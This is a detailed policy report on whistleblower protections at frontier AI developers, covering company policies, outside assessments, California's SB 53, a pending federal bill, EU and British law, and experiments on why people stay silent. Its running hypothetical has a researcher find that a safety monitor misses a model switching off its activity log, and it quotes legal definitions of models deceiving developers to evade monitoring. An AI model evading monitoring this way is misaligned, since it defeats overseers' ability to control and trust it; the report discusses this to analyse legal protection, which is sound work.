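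OpenAI then withdrew the terms. According to a memo quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also said that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses and would remove them from its standard exit papers. This meant Kokotajlo would keep his equity, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

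The confidentiality agreements stayed in force. That summer whistleblowers complained to the SEC about some of them, and US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he feared the agreements were stopping staff from going to regulators. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, so any other developer could still propose them.

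### OpenAI's current policy

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. In that version, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but it treated complaints about product launches as disagreements over business decisions and referred them to the teams "who have responsibility for oversight and management of the subject matter". If Dana had worked there, her complaint about the monitor might have gone back to the people who set the launch date.

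In January 2026 OpenAI replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one, which created a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). The category covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". Dana's 40 missed runs would easily meet this definition, which doesn't require the company to have broken a law or a rule. OpenAI's examples include insufficient safeguards against known risks and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks.

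The policy covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else providing services to OpenAI, which might include the staff of a paid evaluator. Under the policy, contractors should normally go to their own employer first if the matter is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI's employees. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

Staff can raise a safety concern with colleagues, managers or the Compliance team. They can also contact Compliance through the Integrity Line, a reporting system that lets them stay anonymous while exchanging messages with the team. Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

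OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, investigates, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It makes no such commitments for safety concerns, and says that their review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may close the matter if it concludes that they are. This makes some sense, because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule engineers on a technical question. But if Dana's manager and the executive above him had both read her results and decided to launch anyway, the review could end without anyone reconsidering their decision.

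OpenAI's policy says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. These authorities include Congress and the California Attorney General, who takes reports of potentially catastrophic dangers. But the policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct that colleagues should report, and outside evaluators are third parties too. The EU appendix accepts that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time. OpenAI (2026) adds, on the web page that introduces the policy, that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing national security as a reason.

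OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Some such exception is necessary, because otherwise an employee could escape a deserved bad appraisal by filing a complaint first. But a bad appraisal is also an obvious way to disguise retaliation.

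The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, although they apply only to misconduct. It also found that the policy gives no right of appeal and, outside the EU, does not promise to ask for a person's consent before revealing their identity.

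AIWI's most serious criticism is that staff may be unable to enforce the policy. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. AIWI says employment contracts usually preserve the company's right to do this, whatever its internal policies promise. It therefore advises people with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it, even internally.

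AIWI supports this advice by citing research that found over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. Most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if every route carried the same risk.

### The other developers

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published part of one the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published part covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published.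 Employees and board members can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and AIWI thought research partners and evaluation organisations could probably use the channel too.

Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer's own conduct. The officer also approves decisions to train and release models, so a researcher who thinks a release broke the policy may have to tell the person who approved it. Anthropic has also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI described as a first among frontier developers. For people outside the company, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a form for reporting security flaws, rewards for finding them, and an email address for reporting ways around its models' safeguards.

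The main source on the policies that remain private is a survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In 2025, FLI sent developers multiple-choice questions about their whistleblowing policies. The table gives the answers FLI published in November, with two exceptions. The entries for OpenAI follow its newer policy, and xAI's entries for contractors and former staff come from an earlier round in July.

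| Company | Dangers that break no rule | Anonymous reports | Contractors | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes | Only in the EU appendix |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with fewer channels | Yes, with fewer channels |
| xAI | No | Yes, but no technical protection specified | No | No |

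Google DeepMind gave some of the most favourable answers. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90 days, and that people may go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. Employees cannot easily hold it to this in public, because the only document it cited was Google's general code of conduct.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said that their policies explicitly cover misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI did not select that option, and its 2026 examples of safety concerns do not include such statements. An OpenAI employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, where a company misstates its test results, would have to rely on the broader wording about misconduct.

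The survey also asked about gag clauses. Anthropic said its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement terms that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements restrict only public disclosure. OpenAI added that it still uses non-disparagement clauses when it and an individual each agree not to criticise the other. Outsiders cannot check these answers because none of the companies publishes all its contracts.

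xAI's answers changed a good deal in four months. The Future of Life Institute recorded in July that xAI allowed no anonymous reports and required management's approval before an investigation could begin. By November it had dropped both restrictions. But in July xAI had also said that its policy covered safety concerns and prohibited five specific forms of retaliation, and in November it said that the policy explicitly covered only violations of the law and named no forms of retaliation. xAI may have rewritten the policy, or two people may have filled in the form differently.

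Meta is not among the companies whose answers FLI published, and it did not reply when Transformer asked about its approach to whistleblowing. Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book criticizing the company, and Meta enforced an arbitration clause in its contract with her that barred her from promoting it. (Arbitration is a private alternative to a court.) At a public event in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

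Microsoft's framework for managing severe AI risks refers staff to the company's existing reporting channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. Stelling and her co-workers at SaferAI, a research organisation, quote this passage in their scoring of such frameworks.

### How outside groups score the promises

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of ten, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, based on what the institute knew of their policies. Each overall score is roughly the average of five category scores, so differences of a tenth of a point mean nothing. Among the categories, Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI 7 for provisions specific to AI safety, but none of the three scored more than 3 for how it investigates reports. All three scored zero for checking whether the system works.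 No company earned any points for offering appeals or for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation. Meta had a good set of reporting channels, including one run by an outside provider, but no provisions specific to AI safety.

Some of the marks look too generous. FLI gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. OpenAI had claimed broad protection for external disclosure in the survey, but its own note and the policy it had published by then mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy, which mentions media leaks, makes the mark even harder to defend. Elsewhere, FLI seems to have given a company's answers little weight. Google scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google DeepMind had said it does this.

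In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks on catastrophic risk against 65 weighted criteria, one of which was "speak-up culture". Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on it, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the rest scored 10% or less. Anthropic did well because its framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It was also the only company to promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework while Stelling and colleagues were still writing.

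The two assessments rank OpenAI and xAI in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because its framework contains no commitment against retaliation, although its separate whistleblowing policy does. In its framework, xAI promises to protect people who report breaches of it, including to government agencies when there is an imminent threat to public safety. Stelling and colleagues gave this a high score, but FLI looked for details such as who is protected and how an investigation works, and found very little. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that scoring involves judgment, and that companies may not do what they have written. An employee choosing between the two companies would learn more from FLI's criteria, but neither assessment shows how either company has treated people who used its reporting channel.

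The assessors also have ties to one another. FLI and SaferAI both signed AIWI's appeal for companies to publish their policies. AIWI used FLI's data to examine OpenAI's 2024 policy, and it recommends FLI's criteria in *Call on AI Companies* as an indication of what a good policy contains. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviewers would be, although the ties don't make any of them wrong.

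### The campaign for publication and a legal threat

AIWI launched that appeal in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI was tracking that had published its whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, not how good those systems are. At Level 0, a company has done little more than state that it has a policy, and at Level 1 it has made the policy public. To reach Level 2, it must also publish evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

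Anthropic's partial policy improved its rating in December. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral, a French developer, still had no published policy. Google DeepMind had told FLI that its policy was public, but a general code of conduct does not meet AIWI's standard. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's moves could put pressure on the others. When AIWI assessed OpenAI's new policy in late January 2026, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta still had not published one.

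No developer had reached Level 2, although publishing such figures is not unusual elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The main weakness of all these assessments is that they measure documents, and statistics would help with that. The statistics would still need careful reading, because a company may receive few reports either because it has few problems or because its employees are afraid to report them.

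AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that at least one AI company had resisted the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually threatens legal action. AIWI had contacted the company and asked its employees whether they supported better internal channels. Koch said that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the campaign began, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position.

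He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so the company has not publicly given its side. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's general questions about whistleblowing, but that is not evidence that either sent the letter. Without the letter's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the company objected to the call for publication or to AIWI's approaches to its staff, which a company might resist for more ordinary reasons.

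## Which disclosures the law protects

A company can't change a statute the way it can change its own whistleblowing policy. If a statute protects Dana's report, her employer can't legally punish her for it, even if she agreed in her contract to keep quiet. Whether a statute protects her depends on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells. Most people who build frontier models work in California, so California law matters most.

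### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

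Employees cannot always tell whether their company is a frontier developer, because many companies keep secret how much computation they use for training. On 26 January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff by the evaluation organisation METR, also named Google and Anthropic among the companies covered by Californian and EU rules.

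SB 53 protects reports of violations and reports of danger. If the danger breaks no law, it protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone or the theft of model weights. LawAI thinks a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Dana very likely qualifies because her job is to test a monitor, but a product manager who saw her results might not.

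The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
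- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets no minimum probability, but the risk has to be "foreseeable and material" and the danger "specific and substantial". A model that switches off its activity log without the monitor noticing is arguably evading control, so a risk that Dana estimates at 5% could qualify. But she would need reasonable grounds for thinking that the flaw could lead to a disaster of that size, which is much harder to show than 40 missed runs. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

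Some very large harms fall outside the definition. A cyberattack that a human directs does not count, whatever its scale. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the model plans attacks for a user, so an employee who reported the danger might have no protection even if the damage ran to billions. Deaths that a model causes in many separate incidents may not count either.

Employees have more protection when they report a violation of the law. California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee, and SB 53 created new violations that they can report. A large frontier developer must now follow its own published safety framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If it ignores its own protocol, as in the example from Bommasani and colleagues, any of its employees in California can report that as a violation.

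Dana can't easily use this route. Her company's policy sets no minimum detection rate, so the 40 misses do not clearly break it. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. But the definition excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour, and Dana staged all 100 runs. She would have to rely on the protection for reporting danger.

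California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. Neither the bill as enacted nor the version in force since January 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, lists journalists, social media or outside evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* is therefore wrong to describe the law as protecting employees "who warn the public". SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027.

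California's Office of Emergency Services is also missing from the list, although it receives the companies' own summaries of risk from internal use. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told that office about a suspected violation, but SB 53 does not clearly protect one who told it about a lawful danger. Dana would be better protected if she reported such a danger to the Attorney General. However, LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Her report could therefore be fully protected even though no authority clearly has the power to act on it.

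Only large frontier developers must have an **anonymous internal channel**. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and every quarter it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. Covered employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" for the belief. LawAI notes that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if her identity leaked.

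The law protects employees better through lawsuits than through fines. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons, which makes a pretext harder to defend. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

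Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An analysis from the California Legislature supports this, listing changes that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Not every change narrowed the law, though. An earlier draft, which LawAI described while the bill was pending, required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

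### Other laws in the United States

Section 1102.5 applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company cannot argue that a safety researcher who reported a violation was only doing her job. It also protects employees whom the company only suspects of reporting something. It does not protect contractors or reports to the press.

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as violations. The Illinois statute, which LawAI quotes, protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Neither law requires the danger to involve 50 casualties or a particular kind of AI misbehaviour, and New York's also protects individual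 contractors. Both laws protect only disclosures to supervisors and public authorities. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give employees there more violations to report.

Trade-secret law has a gap for people who report dangers that break no law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but only if they are made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". If Dana sends her logs to the Attorney General because the launch is dangerous, but does not suspect a violation, this immunity would not cover her. SB 53 forbids her employer to retaliate or to enforce a contract that prevents the report, which should give her a good defence to a lawsuit. But she would be safer if she could also name a rule the company may have broken.

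The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a clause even if it never stopped anyone from reporting. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule by not exempting reports to the agency, and that OpenAI made staff give up any whistleblower award. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. But the rule only covers securities violations, so it would help Dana only if her company had, for example, misled investors about its monitor.

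Labour law restricts gag clauses in severance agreements for a different reason, which is to protect workers' right to discuss their pay and conditions. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering workers a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. This protection does not extend to managers and supervisors. It might help a researcher who complained publicly that her team was overworked, but it would not let her publish the team's test results.

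### The federal bill

Congress has considered one bill written specifically for AI whistleblowers, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025; S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

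The bill would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to the press. Reports to Congress matter because it can hold hearings about dangers that no agency has the power to regulate.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days. She could win her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract, policy or arbitration agreement could waive these rights. If the Act had been law in 2024, OpenAI could still have asked departing staff to sign its exit agreement, but the agreement could not have removed their protection for going to Congress.

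In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026), written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues propose amendments to the bill, which both organizations support. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Dana's manager has responded to her concern by pointing to access controls, so the company could argue that it responded appropriately and that she has no protection. Gitau and colleagues say she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. This overstates the problem a little, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that there has been an AI violation. But a reasonable belief about two things is harder to defend than one about a single thing, and removing "failure to appropriately respond" would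 burden honest employers very little.

Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and to outside evaluators. They want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Another proposal would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Others would protect employees whose visas depend on their employer and, like Rule 21F-17, forbid contracts that discourage reporting.

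They also want the double back pay to explicitly include equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court ignored the equity, doubling an engineer's lost cash pay would only about match her normal total pay, and she could still lose shares that had risen in value.

The bill has moved slowly despite support from both parties. It went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in favour of it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment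 with adding them. In late September, according to The Legal 500, Grassley tried and failed to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip a vote if no senator objects.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Members were still negotiating on 1 December over what to attach to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Unless the protections pass, with the defence bill or separately, before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, the bill containing them will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It could still pass under Democratic control, since three of its five original co-sponsors are Democrats, but Grassley, a Republican, will lose his committee chairmanship.

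Another federal bill could weaken SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it removed the duties that SB 53 imposes on developers, employees would have fewer violations to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived. Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of the bill's two authors was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict.

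### Public disclosure in the EU and Britain

The EU and Britain both protect some people who go public, and make that protection easier to get as the danger grows. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies Directive 2019/1937 to people who report infringements of the Act. Kodama and Chen explain that this protection is enforceable from August 2026 for staff whose contracts fall under EU law. The Directive also covers contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers.

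The Directive protects employees who report a suspected breach, and its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that released a model with a monitor it knew was weak might be in breach. Employees in the EU therefore have less need than employees in California for separate protection when they report dangers that break no law.

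The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has an online tool for sending reports confidentially or anonymously. People can then answer questions and receive updates through a secure inbox. They don't have to report internally first. The tool sends their reports to specialists, but their legal protection comes from the Directive.

Article 15 of the Directive protects public disclosure in any of three situations:

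- The person reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

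If Dana worked in Berlin and the launch were two weeks away, she might be able to go straight to a newspaper in the second situation. The Directive's reference to a risk of irreversible damage helps her, because she would not have to show that a disaster was likely. But a court might not consider a 5% chance "manifest", and she would be taking a large personal risk on an untested point. The Directive overrides confidentiality agreements only for information that she reasonably thought was necessary to reveal the breach, so she could probably publish the number of misses, but not instructions for repeating them.

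Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer is acting lawfully. To be protected when she goes to the press, a worker must normally have raised the matter already, or fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Section 43H removes those conditions if the matter is "of an exceptionally serious nature". She must still reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in all the circumstances.

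A tribunal that applies section 43H has to consider whom the worker told, which could make a confidential report to a competent outside evaluator easier to defend than a post on social media. Under the EU Directive, a private report to an evaluator may be neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so the worker could have weaker protection than if they had gone public.

These rules are of little use to most AI employees, because few of them work in the EU. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, which is also outside it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may protect more of them. The developers that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised not to retaliate against anyone who learns about systemic risks through work for the company and reports them to authorities. The promise could cover contractors outside Europe,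 and it applies to risks as well as breaches. However, the code is voluntary, and it is unclear whether an individual could sue a company for breaking the promise.

### How far protection should go

LawAI argues that the law should protect employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. Its example is a company that releases a model after its own tests show that users can get very effective help with biological weapons. It would be odd to protect an employee who reported a missing form but not one who reported this release. The standard of "substantial and specific danger" is also familiar, since federal employees have had similar protection for decades.

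The main objection is that safety researchers often disagree about risk. If every disagreement counted as a protected report, a manager could struggle to discipline a poor performer who had once objected to a launch, and companies would find it hard to know in advance which complaints the law covered. But New York and Illinois already impose this standard on employers generally. These objections justify requiring a reasonable belief, but not SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties, which excludes dangers that would kill dozens of people.

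Contractors often do the same work as staff. LawAI notes that frontier developers frequently hire them for safety evaluations, so a law that covers only employees lets a company reduce its exposure to whistleblowers by outsourcing its tests. However, contractors may work for several rivals, and developers may share less with them if they fear a leak. This is a good reason to protect only disclosures to authorities that can keep secrets, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because employees know at least as many secrets.

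Evaluation companies are a harder case. Gitau and colleagues compare them with contractors of listed companies, whose staff gained protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the Supreme Court decided Lawson v. FMR in 2014. But that ruling covered retaliation by the contractor that employed them, and Halden's staff mainly fear that the developer will stop hiring Halden. A law against this would have to let courts examine why a customer did not renew a contract, and customers have many legitimate reasons not to. Gitau and colleagues would allow such claims. A narrower rule could forbid developers to cancel an existing contract, or to enforce its confidentiality terms, because of a report to a regulator.

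Protecting disclosures to the press is the most controversial step. Publication carries security risks, and LawAI warns that an overly broad law could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. But Gitau and colleagues argue that staff now lose all protection if they go outside official channels, even when those channels demonstrably do not work. They would protect public disclosure when a report has failed, when reporting would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

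They overstate when they call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the United States, because federal employees can have it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was removing marshals from some overnight missions. A similar rule for AI companies would need to limit what people can disclose as well as when. The proposal excludes only classified information, so it might protect someone who published a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. The EU's condition that the information be necessary to reveal the breach would exclude most such disclosures.

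### Dana and Halden under each law

The table assumes that Dana works where each law applies, reasonably believes the launch is dangerous, and has no clear violation to report. "Yes" means the law would probably protect her from retaliation. The last column covers retaliation by the developer against Halden or its staff after a report to a regulator. The last two rows cover gags and lawsuits instead of retaliation.

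| Law | Dana tells her managers | Dana tells an authority | Dana tells an evaluator or the press | Halden reports to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it is the Attorney General or a federal authority | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Only if she suspects a violation | Only if she suspects a violation | No | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes, usually after telling her employer | No | No, though it covers individual contractors |
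| Illinois | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate | Same condition; includes Congress | No | No, though it covers individual contractors |
| The Act with the July 2026 proposals | Yes | Yes | Public disclosure only, if reporting failed or would be futile, or danger is imminent | Yes |
| EU Directive | If she suspects a breach of the AI Act | If she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Press only under Article 15; evaluator unclear | Yes for staff, and for Halden through them |
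| British law | Yes | Yes, if the authority is responsible for the matter | Either, if exceptionally serious and reasonable | Usually protects staff only against Halden |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | SEC only, about securities violations | No | Staff only, on the same terms |
| Trade-secret immunity | No | Only in confidence, about a suspected violation | No | Staff only, on the same terms |

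## Experiments and surveys on why people stay silent

An employee may keep quiet even where the law protects her from dismissal. She may fear that colleagues will avoid her or that other companies will refuse to hire her, or she may think a report would achieve nothing. These motives are hard to study inside real companies because researchers cannot count the wrongdoing that nobody reported. In a laboratory, they can see every lie and every decision to stay silent, and they can change one condition at a time.

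### Colleagues and future employers

Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody Likes a Rat*, tested how groups treat members who report lies. They had 192 students play nine rounds of a game in groups of two or three. In each round, a computer gave every player a random amount of "true" earnings, and each player then stated an amount, which could be higher. Players received the amount they stated, but if anyone in the group reported, everyone who had lied, including the person who reported, lost three times their overstatement. A player who drew 100 points and claimed 300 would gain 300 if nobody reported and lose 300 if somebody did.

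Players could see each other's true and stated earnings. The lies cost the rest of the group nothing and reporting paid nothing, so purely selfish players would always lie and never report. But when the computer assigned players to groups at random, those who saw a lie reported it 32% of the time, and 56% of lies led to a fine.

The other half of the students could choose who joined their groups. After the third and sixth rounds, one player had to leave each group of three and could join a group only if all its members voted to accept them. The members knew whether the player had reported anyone. A player whom no group accepted earned nothing for the next three rounds. Under these rules, players who saw a lie reported it only 17% of the time, and only 24% of lies led to a fine. Lying was already more common in the first three rounds, before any group had voted.

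On average, 70% of voters vetoed a player who had reported someone, compared with 48% for a player who had not. If two members vote independently at those rates, their group will admit a reporter 9% of the time and a non-reporter 27% of the time. Even voters who had not lied in the previous three rounds tended to veto reporters. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people know they might be tempted to lie later and would rather not have a reporter around. Voters vetoed players whose stated earnings were suspiciously high only 30% of the time.

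According to Reuben and Stephenson, honest players were no less willing to report lies, but they saw fewer of them because the voting tended to separate them from the liars. Liars seldom reported because they would have fined themselves. Something similar could happen at an AI company without any dismissals, if teams prefer recruits who will not cause trouble. The comparison is imperfect because the lies in the game hurt nobody, and colleagues may think better of someone who reports a danger to the public.

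Future employers may also be wary of whistleblowers. In *Stuck between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2021), accounting professionals assessed a job candidate before and after learning that the candidate had once blown the whistle. They became less willing to recommend a strong candidate, though they were stating what they would do rather than making real job offers. Some people expect this penalty before they have had a career. *Whistleblowers Need Not Apply*, a law review article, describes a 2015 class whose students had little or no work experience and were unwilling to accept the consequences of whistleblowing even in a classroom exercise.

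How much this would hurt Dana depends on whether employers act separately. Suppose five companies do her kind of work and each would normally have a 50% chance of hiring her. If they decide independently, she has a 97% chance of at least one offer. If her reputation halves her chance at each company, she still has a 76% chance of an offer when they decide independently, but no chance if they share a blacklist that includes her.

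### Legal protection and false reports

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied what happens when an employer cannot dismiss an employee who has reported wrongdoing. They recruited 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, for several versions of a 30-round game. In each round, an employer could break a fictitious law to gain 50 points, which took up to 70 points from a bystander. An employee saw what the employer had done and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the rules protected employees who had reported.

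Some employees were more productive than the replacement the employer could hire and others were less, so the employer had a financial reason to dismiss the less productive ones whether or not they had reported anything.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| More productive employees report real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| More productive employees make a false report | 14% | 38% |
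| Less productive employees report real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employees make a false report | 23% | 81% |
| Prosecutor investigates after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Wrongdoing that nobody detects | 29% | 38% |

(The false-report rates are for rounds in which the employer had done nothing wrong.)

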